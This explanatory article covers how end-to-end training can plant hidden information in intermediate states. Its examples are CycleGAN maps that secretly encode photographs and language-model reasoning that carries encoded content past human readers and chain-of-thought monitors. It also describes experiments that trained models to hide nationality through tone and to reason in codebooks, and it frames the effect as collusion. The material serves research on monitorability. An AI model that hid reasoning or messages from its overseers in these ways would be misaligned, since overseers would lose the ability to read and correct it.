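# Hidden information in predicted intermediate states under end-to-end training

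## What a predicted intermediate state is and how training reaches it

Many AI systems work in stages, and the output of one stage is the input of the next. An *intermediate state* is one of these in-between outputs that people may also want to read at face value. For example, one network draws a street map from an aerial photograph, and another redraws the photograph from the map. A weather model predicts tomorrow's weather, then uses that prediction to predict the weather for the day after. A bird classifier estimates the colour of the wings and names the species from that estimate. A language model writes a paragraph of reasoning and then gives an answer.

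Engineers often train the stages together, using errors in the final output to adjust every stage, including the first. This is *end-to-end training*, and it often gives better final results than training each stage alone. It can also put information in the intermediate state that a person looking at it would not find. The map-drawing network is a real example. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) found that an image-translation system stored details of the photograph in its maps, in a pattern too faint to see.

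### Two jobs and two losses

The first stage takes the input $x$ and computes the intermediate state $z = f_\theta(x)$. The second stage takes $z$ and computes the final output $\hat y = g_\phi(z)$. The parameters of the two stages, $\theta$ and $\phi$, are the numbers that training adjusts.

The state $z$ should be accurate, or at least readable, in itself. The forecast should match tomorrow's weather, and the map should look like a map. The state should also be useful to the second stage. People build systems this way because these two requirements overlap a good deal. For example, knowing that a bird's wings are black narrows down its species. But suppose two species both have black wings and differ only in the beak. If the wing-colour estimate shifts slightly with the shape of the beak, it becomes a much better input for naming the bird without becoming a better estimate of wing colour.

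Training scores the two jobs separately. A *loss* is a number that measures how bad an output is, and training consists of changing the parameters to make it smaller. The *local loss* judges $z$ by itself, for example by its match to a measured state. The *later loss* judges what comes out after the second stage has used $z$. End-to-end training typically minimises a weighted sum:

$$L = L_{\text{local}}(z) + \lambda\, L_{\text{later}}(\hat y)$$

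where $\lambda$ sets how much the final result counts. Concept-based models, the family to which the bird classifier belongs, follow this pattern closely. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes a concept loss that compares the predicted concepts with human annotations and a task loss that compares the predicted species with the true one. Developers can minimise the sum jointly, or they can train the first stage on its own and only then train the second.

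Sometimes there is no local loss. Developers often train language models with a reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so the reasoning text is not scored directly.

### How an error at the end changes the first stage

The *gradient* of a loss is the list of its derivatives, one for each parameter. Each derivative is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes. A training step uses the gradient to move every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and training repeats this step with new data.

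*Backpropagation* is the standard method for computing the gradient. It applies the chain rule of calculus, starting at the loss and working back towards the input. For the two-stage system, the gradient of the later loss with respect to the first stage's parameters is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{later}}}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{later}}}{\partial \hat y}\cdot\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial z}\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta}.$$

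From right to left, the factors are the effect of the parameters on the state, the effect of the state on the final output, and the effect of the final output on the loss. (When these quantities are lists of numbers, the factors are matrices, but the rule is the same.)

The middle factor matters most for hidden information because it covers every way the second stage responds to $z$, including responses to differences that no person would notice. If a slightly lighter pixel in one corner of the map would improve the redrawn photograph, the gradient pushes the first stage to lighten that pixel. Only the local loss, which is not part of this product, can represent what $z$ means to a reader, and only as far as it measures that meaning. The later loss also trains $\phi$, so the second stage can become tuned to whatever the first stage has started to put into $z$.

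The weather model uses the same network for both stages, so the same parameters are used twice in computing the second day's forecast. Training on the error in that forecast therefore also changes how the network predicts the first day.

A programmer can cut this path with a *stop-gradient*, an operation that returns its input unchanged but whose output backpropagation treats as a constant. The documentation of JAX, a numerical computing library, gives the example of $x^2$ at $x = 3$, where the value is 9 and the derivative is 6. With a stop-gradient around $x$, the value is still 9 but the derivative is 0. A stop-gradient between the two stages makes $\partial \hat y/\partial\theta$ zero. The second stage still receives $z$ and learns from the later loss, while the first stage learns only from the local loss.

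### When the state is text

The chain rule only works if the state can change by small amounts, as pixel values, temperatures and concept scores can. In the usual setup, text can't change this way, because a language model samples its output from a list of discrete *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and the word "black" can't be moved by 0.01. So $\partial z/\partial\theta$ does not exist, and a reward on the answer can't reach the reasoning through the chain rule.

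It reaches it by another route, the *policy gradient*. The text $z$ is discrete, but the probability $p_\theta(z \mid x)$ with which the model writes it varies smoothly with the parameters. Let $R(z)$ be the reward that follows a given text. The average reward is a sum over all possible texts, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_z p_\theta(z \mid x)\,R(z) = \sum_z p_\theta(z \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z \mid x)\,R(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z \mid x)\big].$$

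The first step uses the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$. The last expression is an average, so sampling can estimate it. The model writes several paragraphs of reasoning for the same question, each leading to an answer that receives a reward, and training raises the probability of each paragraph in proportion to its reward. In practice, developers first subtract a *baseline*, such as the average reward, from each reward so that paragraphs with below-average results become less likely. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the reward for the answer adjusts the probability of every token in the paragraph.

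Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, place this method and ordinary backpropagation in a single framework and show how to combine them in systems that mix sampled and computed values. They also explain that the policy gradient needs only the reward's value, not its derivative, so it works with discrete text and with rewards such as "correct" or "incorrect". The drawback they describe is that its estimates are usually noisier, and the noise tends to grow with the number of sampled values.

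That difference probably matters for hidden information. Backpropagation gives a separate direction of improvement for each pixel of a map, while the policy gradient gives one number for a whole paragraph. Under the policy gradient, the model must also write a useful variant by chance before training can make it more common. This is some reason to expect finely tuned codes to develop more slowly in text than in images, though they could still develop.

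A formula in Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, makes the lack of a local loss explicit. With a reward of 1 for the correct answer $y$ and 0 for anything else, the expected reward on a question is the probability of that answer:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(y \mid x, z)\,\pi(z \mid x).$$

The reasoning $z$ affects the training objective only through how often it leads to the correct answer. Two texts that do so equally often score the same, even if one is plain English and the other is unintelligible to everyone but the model.

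### Defining hidden information

*Hidden information* is information that a later step can recover from an intermediate state but that is absent from the state's ordinary meaning. Information theory offers a way to write most of this down. The *entropy* $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ in bits, and the *mutual information* between $X$ and $Z$ is the amount by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other:

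$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X \mid Z).$$

Now let $M$ stand for the ordinary meaning of $Z$, in other words what a reader takes from it. The information about the input that remains in the state once the reader has extracted that meaning is the conditional mutual information

$$I(X;Z \mid M) = H(X \mid M) - H(X \mid Z, M).$$

Suppose there are eight equally likely photographs, so identifying one takes 3 bits. The visible streets on the map narrow the choice to four, which gives the reader 1 bit. If the exact pixel values pick out a single photograph, the map carries all 3 bits, and 2 of them are hidden.

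The closest published measure comes from research on concept-based models. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) uses $I(y; \hat c \mid c)$, where $\hat c$ is the set of predicted concepts, $c$ the true concepts and $y$ the label that the second stage should predict. Unlike the definition above, this measure counts only information about the label, not other information about the input, and it takes the meaning of the prediction from the true annotation instead of from what somebody reads off the prediction. Both choices make the quantity easier to estimate, since an annotated data set contains $c$ and $y$.

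Taken literally, though, the formula $I(X;Z \mid M)$ would imply hidden information almost everywhere, because a network's unrounded outputs nearly always differ at least slightly from one input to the next. The definition in words therefore requires that a later step be able to recover the information.

### Why ordinary meaning needs a reader

Mutual information does not depend on how much computation it takes to extract the information. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of intercepted encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with the enemy's plans because unlimited computation would reveal the plans. Someone who cannot break the cipher still learns nothing from the messages. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a fixed family of predictors, as how much better the best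 member of the family can predict $Y$ with $X$ than without it.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, apply the idea to two readers of the same text. (Steganography is concealing a message inside something that looks ordinary.) One reader can decode whatever the text contains, and the other has similar abilities but does not know any code. If the text improves the first reader's performance on some task more than the second's, the difference measures what is hidden from the second reader.

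Whether information counts as hidden depends on the reader, as experiments by Anwar and colleagues show. In one, they trained a language model to summarise loan applications and then predict the decision from its own summary. In the data, the applicant's nationality determined the decision. The training penalised any mention of nationality and rewarded a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones. A reader who checks the summary only for stated facts will miss this signal. But the original model, without this training, predicted the decision from the summaries as accurately as the trained one, at 88 per cent, because any competent reader can pick up tone, so no information was hidden by the researchers' measure.

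How much information is hidden also depends on the task. Anwar and colleagues scrambled the letters in reasoning texts with a simple substitution cipher that leaves numerals alone. A model without the key could still use the numbers to answer the questions, so the cipher hid almost nothing needed for that task, but it hid a great deal of what was needed to detect remarks in which the writer mentions being tested.

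Any claim about hidden information depends on a choice of reader. That choice is easier for a physical state, whose variables have units, or for a concept such as "black wings", where annotators have decided what counts as black. For a page of reasoning, "ordinary meaning" has to be something like what a competent speaker would understand, which leaves more room for argument.

### Three problems that look alike

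People often confuse hidden information with two other faults of written reasoning: explanations that do not match the real cause of an answer, and text that is merely hard to read. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) separated hidden information from mismatched explanations by deliberately building a model with each fault (*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*).

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) produced hidden information, which they call encoded reasoning, by training a language model on reasoning in which a fixed codebook replaced the numerals and key terms. Such a model depends on its text to reach the answer, but it uses the text by a convention that goes beyond the normal meaning of the words. For the mismatched explanation, they added the correct answer to each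 question and trained the model to write out a full derivation. That derivation can be clear and correct and conceal nothing, but the answer didn't come from it. They describe faithfulness as a relation between the text and the computation behind the answer, so nobody can establish it by inspecting the text alone.

Hard-to-read text is a separate case, because a reader can see that it is hard to read. Sullivan and Koller call it language drift. One of their milder examples is "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. A reader who learns the jargon can understand this fully, but it is harder to tell whether stranger passages contain something a reader would miss. Sullivan and Koller cite an experiment by Jose in which removing the illegible parts of a model's reasoning considerably harmed its performance, so those parts were evidently of some use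 to the model. But Anwar and colleagues point out that odd text can be a harmless by-product of training, and that text with a concealed message can look normal. How odd a text looks is therefore only weak evidence of whether it hides information.

Researchers group steganography, language drift and after-the-fact justification in different ways. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, treat readability and faithfulness as separate conditions but count steganography as a form of unfaithfulness, on the grounds that it too misleads anyone monitoring the text. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy posted on the forum LessWrong, puts steganography and language drift together under encoded reasoning and after-the-fact justification in another category. Separating all three is more useful in practice because the remedies differ. Rewriting a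 text in plainer words makes it easier to read and may destroy a code that depended on the exact wording, but it doesn't help when the cause of an answer was never in the text.

None of the three requires an intention to deceive. In human steganography, a sender means to hide a message. In a network trained end to end, the gradient of the later loss is enough to produce hidden information, because it favours any change to the state that improves the final result, including some that a person cannot see. This can happen in a map-drawing network that has no information about whether anyone will look at its maps. A capable language model might also conceal its reasoning deliberately, but finding hidden information in its text would not establish whether it had done so.

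## Why a later loss rewards extra information: a worked example

A later loss favours hidden information in an intermediate state when four conditions hold together:

1. The later stage needs something that the readable content leaves out. A street map omits the colours of the roofs, and a network that has to redraw the photograph needs them. Without such a need the extra information would be worthless. As Anwar and colleagues argue, a concealed message has value only through the decisions it improves.
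2. The state has room to spare, so that several different values mean the same thing to a reader. Huo and Xiang (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication*, describe this with *synonymous mappings*, which assign to each meaning a class of symbols that all express it. If every class had a single member, there would be no room.
3. The local loss tolerates small deviations. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) identifies this as a design flaw in concept-based models, because their training requires each value to predict its concept but does not restrict what else the value encodes.
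4. The later loss can change what the first stage outputs, through backpropagation or through a policy gradient.

A model with one visible number and one hidden number shows how these conditions interact.

### The model

Suppose stage one should output a number $a$, such as the brightness of one spot on the map. It also has access to a number $b$, such as the brightness of the roof at that spot, which is unrelated to $a$. Stage two knows $a$ and must recover $b$. Stage one can help by adding a small multiple of $b$ to its output:

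$$z = a + \varepsilon b + \sigma n.$$

Here $b$ and $n$ are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The term $\sigma n$ is noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, which might come from rounding or compression. Training adjusts $\varepsilon$, the strength of the hidden signal, and $\varepsilon = 0$ gives a clean output.

The local loss is the mean squared difference between $z$ and $a$, which is $\varepsilon^2 + \sigma^2$. Training can't change $\sigma^2$, so only $\varepsilon^2$ matters. For the later loss, stage two subtracts $a$ from $z$ and multiplies the remainder by some number $w$ to get its estimate of $b$. The mean squared error of that estimate is

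$$(1 - w\varepsilon)^2 + w^2\sigma^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $w = \varepsilon/(\sigma^2 + \varepsilon^2)$, and the error becomes $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\varepsilon^2)$. With no signal the error is 1, the same as guessing the average value of $b$ every time. Apart from the constant, the total loss is

$$L(\varepsilon) = \lambda\varepsilon^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\varepsilon^2}.$$

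The weight $\lambda$ now multiplies the local loss instead of the later one. Only the ratio of the two weights affects the result, and with this choice a larger $\lambda$ enforces the local loss more strictly.

### How strong the hidden signal becomes

Write $u = \varepsilon^2$. Then

$$\frac{dL}{du} = \lambda - \frac{\sigma^2}{(\sigma^2+u)^2},$$

which is zero when $\sigma^2 + u = \sigma/\sqrt{\lambda}$. The best signal strength is therefore

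$$\varepsilon^2 = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\lambda}} - \sigma^2.$$

The derivative increases with $u$, so this point is a minimum. The right-hand side is positive exactly when $\lambda\sigma^2 < 1$. Otherwise the loss rises as $\varepsilon$ moves away from zero, so the clean output is best.

| Local weight $\lambda$ | Noise $\sigma$ | Best $\varepsilon$ | Error on $b$ | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
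| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With $\lambda = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the signal cuts the error on $b$ from 1 to 0.1 and adds only 0.09 to the local loss, so the total falls from 1 to 0.19. Suppose a developer makes the local loss a hundred times stricter ($\lambda = 100$), but the channel noise is also ten times smaller ($\sigma = 0.01$). The signal shrinks to a tenth of its former strength, a deviation of about 0.03 in $z$. Stage two can still recover $b$ just as accurately, because the noise has shrunk by the same factor, but a person inspecting $z$ would find the signal much harder to see. With the same strict loss and the original noise, $\lambda\sigma^2$ equals 1 and the signal vanishes.

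So a strict local loss isn't enough by itself. What matters is the product $s = \sigma\sqrt{\lambda}$. At the minimum the error on $b$ is $s$ and the total loss is $2s - s^2$, whichever of the two factors is small. The hidden information, in the sense of the conditional mutual information defined earlier, is

$$I(b;z\mid a) = \tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\sigma^2}\right) = \tfrac12\log_2\frac1s,$$

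or about 1.7 bits when $s = 0.1$. That is little for one number, but an image of 256 by 256 pixels, each with its own signal of this kind, would hold about 109,000 bits, or 14 kilobytes.

In this model, no code does better than adding a multiple of $b$. A signal of average power $\varepsilon^2$ in Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ can convey at most $\tfrac12\log_2(1+\varepsilon^2/\sigma^2)$ bits, and describing $b$ with a mean squared error of $D$ takes at least $\tfrac12\log_2(1/D)$ bits. Together these limits give $D \ge \sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\varepsilon^2)$, and this method reaches that bound.

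The least realistic assumption is probably that stage two knows $a$. If it doesn't, and $a$ has variance 1, then $a$ acts as extra noise and the condition for a signal becomes $\lambda(1+\sigma^2) < 1$. The first row of the table doesn't meet this condition, so adding a multiple of $b$ would not help there. But a network that receives a whole map can often infer $a$ from the surroundings. In a flat grey region, for example, the neighbouring pixels show what colour a pixel should have been. Some codes also work without the receiver knowing $a$. Max Costa's "dirty-paper coding" lets a sender who knows $a$ convey as much, over long messages, as if $a$ were absent.

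Control theorists have studied a closely related trade-off since 1968, when Hans Witsenhausen posed a problem about two controllers that try to bring a number to zero. The first controller observes the number exactly but is penalized for changing it. The second can change it without penalty but sees only a noisy version of what the first has left. The first controller's actions both regulate the system and send a message through it, so Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Implicit and explicit communication in decentralized control*, call this implicit communication.

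In *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, Zhu and Başar (2026) extend the problem to longer chains. When the signalling controllers use linear rules, the final error has the form $PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the variance of the state and $R$ is the variance of the noise. Setting $P = \varepsilon^2$ and $R = \sigma^2$ and dividing by $\varepsilon^2$ gives the error on $b$ above. They also find that a larger penalty on an intermediate controller's own action suppresses that action. But in the two-stage problem, at a standard parameter setting, a rule with only two output values outperforms every linear rule. Hidden codes therefore need not be multiples of the hidden variable, and a search for linear correlations could miss some of them.

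### Why the clean output is unstable

The formula for the minimum gives the best signal but doesn't show that training will find it from a clean start. For small $\varepsilon$,

$$L(\varepsilon) \approx 1 + \left(\lambda - \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\right)\varepsilon^2 + \frac{\varepsilon^4}{\sigma^4}.$$

The loss has no term linear in $\varepsilon$, so at exactly $\varepsilon = 0$ the gradient is zero and training would leave the output clean. But if $\lambda\sigma^2 < 1$, the coefficient of $\varepsilon^2$ is negative, and the clean output is a local maximum of the loss. The penalty and the benefit both grow with $\varepsilon^2$, at rates $\lambda$ and $1/\sigma^2$ respectively. In the first row of the table these rates are 1 and 100.

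This expansion assumes that stage two always uses the best $w$ for the current signal. Early in training it has not yet learnt to do so, and it's fair to ask whether a signal can begin when stage two ignores it. Treating $w$ as a separate parameter answers this. Near $\varepsilon = w = 0$, gradient descent on the total loss moves the two parameters at the rates

$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt} = 2w - 2\lambda\varepsilon, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = 2\varepsilon - 2\sigma^2 w.$$

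If $w$ is zero, a signal brings no benefit, and if $\varepsilon$ is zero, stage two has nothing to use. But once either is nonzero, it pushes the other away from zero too. The terms with minus signs pull both back toward zero. They outweigh this push when $\lambda\sigma^2 > 1$ but not when $\lambda\sigma^2 < 1$, which is the same threshold as before. Since networks start from random parameters, some accidental correlation is nearly always present, and its sign helps decide whether the code ends up using $+b$ or $-b$, which work equally well.

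$\varepsilon$ can grow quickly. In the first setting, if each training step is 0.001 times the gradient and stage two keeps up with the changes in $\varepsilon$, then $\varepsilon$ grows by about 20 per cent per step at first and goes from 0.001 to 0.01 in 13 steps. Chu and colleagues saw a second network adapt in this way in their image-translation system. As training went on, smaller and smaller changes to a map were enough to make that network draw a chosen photograph.

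Similar thresholds appear in *variational autoencoders*, networks that compress an input into a noisy code and then reconstruct the input from it, with a penalty of weight $\beta$ on the information in the code. *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE* (2023) shows that, in a linear version, a code carrying no information is stable only if $\beta$ exceeds a value set by the data. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) obtains its criterion by the same kind of second-order expansion. Researchers call the empty code "posterior collapse" and try to avoid it, because the code is supposed to carry information. A developer who wants to keep extra information out of an intermediate state has the opposite goal, but the mathematics is much the same.

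### With a stop-gradient on the state

A stop-gradient on $z$ removes the later loss from stage one's gradient. What remains is

$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt} = -2\lambda\varepsilon,$$

so the signal decays towards zero at any noise level. Stage two, though, still moves towards $w = \varepsilon/(\sigma^2+\varepsilon^2)$ for whatever $\varepsilon$ it receives. Suppose training ends with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ left over and $\sigma = 0.01$. The error on $b$ is then 0.5, which means that stage two recovers half the variance of $b$ from a signal that no loss encouraged.

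An accidental signal also decays only if the local loss penalizes the deviation that carries it. Otherwise, $\lambda$ is effectively zero for that deviation and nothing removes the signal. This happens in concept-based classifiers even when developers train the stages separately. The stop-gradient does keep the signal's usefulness to stage two from making it grow. Its drawback in this model is that stage two's error on $b$ stays close to 1 when it could have been 0.1.

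### With a sampled, discrete state

Now let the state be a word, which stage one samples with probability $p_\theta(z\mid a,b)$. The word receives a local reward for describing $a$ correctly and a later reward for how well stage two does with it. The policy gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{local}} + r_{\text{later}}] = \mathbb{E}\big[\big(r_{\text{local}}(a,z) + r_{\text{later}}(b,z)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z\mid a,b)\big].$$

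The policy gradient uses the later reward as a plain number, so it needs no derivative of stage two with respect to $z$. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) notes that this estimator is unbiased under suitable conditions, so on average it points in the direction that raises the total reward. In the Gaussian model, where both methods apply, the policy gradient for $\varepsilon$ equals, on average, the gradient from backpropagation.

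A stop-gradient on the sampled word changes nothing, because the method already treats the word as a constant. Schulman and colleagues make this explicit in their general theorem. To remove the incentive, a developer has to leave the later reward out of the number that multiplies stage one's log-probabilities.

For a concrete case, suppose stage one has to report that a house is large and can write either "big" or "large". It also sees the result of a coin toss. Stage two sees only the word and earns a reward of 1 for naming the toss correctly. Stage one writes "big" with probability $\tfrac12+\delta$ after heads and $\tfrac12-\delta$ after tails. Stage two answers "heads" with probability $\tfrac12+\rho$ if it receives "big" and $\tfrac12-\rho$ if it receives "large". The chance of success is

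$$\left(\tfrac12+\delta\right)\left(\tfrac12+\rho\right) + \left(\tfrac12-\delta\right)\left(\tfrac12-\rho\right) = \tfrac12 + 2\delta\rho.$$

The derivatives are $2\rho$ for stage one and $2\delta$ for stage two, so once again an accidental bias in either stage pushes the other to develop one. If $\rho = 0.1$ and the coin shows heads, "big" is rewarded 60 per cent of the time and "large" 40 per cent. Subtracting the average reward gives "big" an advantage of 0.1 and "large" an advantage of −0.1, so training makes "big" more common after heads. The local reward doesn't counteract this, because both words describe the house equally well.

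A penalty of $\lambda\delta^2$ on biased word choice weakens this code but does not eliminate it. Once stage two relies fully on the word, the chance of success rises linearly with $\delta$, while the penalty rises with $\delta^2$. For $\lambda \ge 1$, the best bias is therefore $1/(2\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 10$, stage two identifies the toss correctly 55 per cent of the time.

Noise in the rewards mostly affects the speed of learning. Telling a 60 per cent success rate from a 40 per cent one takes roughly a hundred trials of each word. If $\rho$ is only 0.01, it takes about ten thousand. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proposes passing gradients between agents through their messages because the richer feedback reduces the trial and error needed to find a working protocol.

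Codes can still arise from reward alone. In *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) analyse a sender and a receiver whose signals initially mean nothing. Both choose each action with a probability proportional to the rewards it has earned so far. The receiver starts out doing no better than chance, and Hu and colleagues prove that the expected reward then rises on average and converges. The resulting code may be imperfect, with two signals sharing a meaning or one signal covering two states. Their learning rule differs from the policy gradient that developers use for language models, but it also passes no derivative through the signal.

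*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai et al., 2026) trains language models in almost exactly this arrangement. One model writes an evaluation of several candidate answers, and a second model scores each answer after reading the question, the answers and the evaluation. The first model's reward is the log-likelihood that the second assigns to the correct ranking. Both models learn at every step. The evaluation is not scored on its own, except for a penalty if it breaks the required format.

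On held-out data, this system agreed with the correct rankings slightly better than a version in which the first model had a separate reward for its own written scores (0.712 against 0.706 on Kendall's $\tau$, where 1 is perfect agreement). Clearer arguments in plain English could produce the same gain, so the gain is not evidence of a hidden code. The second model also receives the question and the answers, so the first model's text doesn't need to convey facts about them. The text can add the results of work the first model has already done, and a hidden code would have to carry those results.

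When a language model reasons and then answers, one network does both jobs. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) rewards a reasoning text $z$ with the probability $\pi_\theta(y^\star\mid x,z)$ that the same model then gives to the correct answer $y^\star$. The gradient has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\pi_\theta(y^\star\mid x,z)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x) + \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^\star\mid x,z)\big)\big].$$

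The first part makes useful texts more likely, and the second makes the model better at getting the correct answer from them. The two parts correspond to $\varepsilon$ and $w$ in the Gaussian model, except that here a single update to one set of parameters changes both.

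## Image translation: how CycleGAN stored photographs inside maps

The map-drawing network from the first section is a *CycleGAN*, a system that learns to turn one kind of image into another without matched pairs. It needs only a collection of each kind, such as aerial photographs and street maps. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, because matched pairs are often expensive and sometimes don't exist. For example, nobody has a photograph of what Monet saw while he painted.

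### Two generators, two discriminators and a round trip

Two networks, the *generators*, translate between photographs and maps. $F$ turns a photograph $x$ into a map $Fx$, and $G$ turns a map $y$ into a photograph $Gy$. One *discriminator* network learns to distinguish real maps from generated ones, and another does the same for photographs. Each generator has an *adversarial loss*, which falls when the corresponding discriminator classifies its output as real.

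The adversarial loss measures whether $Fx$ looks like a map, but not whether it is the map of $x$. As Zhu and colleagues point out, a large enough network could assign the maps to the photographs in any order and still produce a realistic collection. They therefore add a *cycle-consistency loss*:

$$L_{\text{cyc}} = \mathbb{E}_x\|GFx - x\|_1 + \mathbb{E}_y\|FGy - y\|_1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences between pixels. The first term turns a photograph into a map and back again, and penalizes any difference from the original. The second does the same for a map. In the original experiments this loss had ten times the weight of the adversarial losses.

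The map $Fx$ is an intermediate state. Its local loss comes from the map discriminator. The later loss is the first cycle term, which is backpropagated through $G$ into $F$.

The adversarial loss makes the intermediate image readable, and the cycle loss makes it depend on the input, as an experiment on street scenes shows. The intermediate image in that experiment is a label map, which uses one colour for road, another for trees and so on. With the cycle loss alone, the network labelled 10 per cent of pixels correctly. With the adversarial losses alone, it labelled 53 per cent correctly but drew the same label map for every photograph. With both, it labelled 58 per cent correctly.

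### Why the return trip cannot be exact

CycleGAN's design assumes that $F$ and $G$ are inverses, so that photographs and maps match one to one. But a single street map fits a vast number of photographs, which differ in roof colour or tree position.

Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two such photographs and that $F$ draws the same map $m$ for both. $G$ then receives the same input twice and returns the same photograph $Gm$. By the triangle inequality,

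$$\|Gm - x_1\|_1 + \|Gm - x_2\|_1 \ge \|x_1 - x_2\|_1.$$

If $F$ produces the same map for both photographs, the two reconstruction errors add up to at least the difference between the photographs. To get below that total, $F$ has to produce two different maps. Since the streets are the same in both photographs, the maps have to differ in ways a map reader wouldn't notice, or they will no longer look like maps.

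Zhu and colleagues noticed, but did not explain, that the reconstructed photographs were often close to the originals even though photographs are much more varied than maps.

### Roof details that the map does not show

Chu and colleagues found the explanation later that year. They trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps for 500 epochs (passes through the data), then gave it a photograph it had not seen in training. The photograph it reconstructed from the map was nearly identical to the original. One white roof in the original has a pattern of black dots. The map shows solid grey there, but the dots reappeared in the right places in the reconstruction. The same thing happened with nearly every photograph they tried, and with CycleGANs trained on other kinds of images.

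"CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography" revealed the signal using adaptive histogram equalization, which increases local contrast in an image. Areas of the generated map that look blank contained more fine texture than a real map shows after the same treatment.

The texture could still have been a harmless by-product, so they also measured how much $G$ depends on it. They added random noise $n$ to the map and recorded how much the reconstructed photograph changed:

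$$V = \mathbb{E}_{x,n}\|G(Fx + n) - GFx\|_1.$$

They averaged over 50 photographs and varied the noise's amplitude (standard deviation) and its spatial correlation, which determines how much neighbouring pixels shift together.

$V$ came close to its maximum at a noise amplitude of only 3/256, or three steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale, which is too small a change for a person to notice. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. But once the spatial correlation reached 2, so that the noise formed soft blotches instead of specks, $V$ fell quickly to its minimum. Most of the information about the photograph is therefore in faint differences between neighbouring pixels. Small shifts in the broad areas of colour, which a person reads as the map, barely affect the reconstruction.

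Another experiment examined the structure of the code. Chu and colleagues edited a tree onto a grass field in two different places, which gave two new photographs, $x'$ and $x''$. The resulting changes in the map were $\Delta' = Fx' - Fx$ and $\Delta'' = Fx'' - Fx$. When they added both changes to the original map, $G$ drew both trees, with no unexpected artefacts. Scaling a change up or down altered the photograph roughly in proportion. For signals this small, $G$ is approximately linear:

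$$G(Fx + \Delta' + \Delta'') \approx GFx + dG\,\Delta' + dG\,\Delta'',$$

where $dG$ is the derivative of $G$ at the original map. This resembles the code in the worked example, where the hidden signal was a multiple of the hidden variable.

However, the code also depends on the map that carries it. Adding $\Delta'$ to an entirely different map did not reliably produce a tree and sometimes produced artefacts. The change also extended far beyond the tree, although $G$ could still draw the tree after the researchers masked out the distant pixels. So there seems to be no fixed pattern that means "tree", and learning to decode one map would not be enough to decode another.

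### An attack in which the receiver cooperates

An *adversarial example* is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a network produce a drastically different output. Chu and colleagues constructed such examples for $G$. They chose a target photograph $x^*$ and an unrelated starting map $y_0$, then used gradient descent to adjust the map's pixels until $G$ drew the target:

$$y^* = \arg\min_y \|Gy - x^*\|.$$

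This worked from virtually any starting map, and the result was visually indistinguishable from the map they started with.

The first term of the cycle loss has almost the same form as the attack's objective. Training minimises $\|GFx - x\|$, so $F$ learns to produce in one pass the kind of map that the attack finds by search. Chu and colleagues therefore describe the training of a CycleGAN as a continual adversarial attack on $G$. In an ordinary attack, the target network is fixed, or its developers train it to resist. CycleGAN training instead adjusts $G$ to lower the same loss as $F$, which makes $G$ more sensitive to the signals that $F$ puts in the map.

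The paper's evidence for this cooperation is that the change needed to turn $y_0$ into $y^*$ shrank during training. It includes no comparison with a $G$ trained apart from $F$, so the growing sensitivity may have other causes. The paper contrasts its result with earlier attacks on variational autoencoders, which needed noticeable changes to the input.

The sensitivity is also a security problem, because someone who can alter a map imperceptibly can choose the photograph that $G$ draws from it.

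In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected machine learning results, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the case both as collusion and as a system meeting its objective as written but not as intended. The second description fits better because one shared loss trains both generators.

### Adding noise to the round trip

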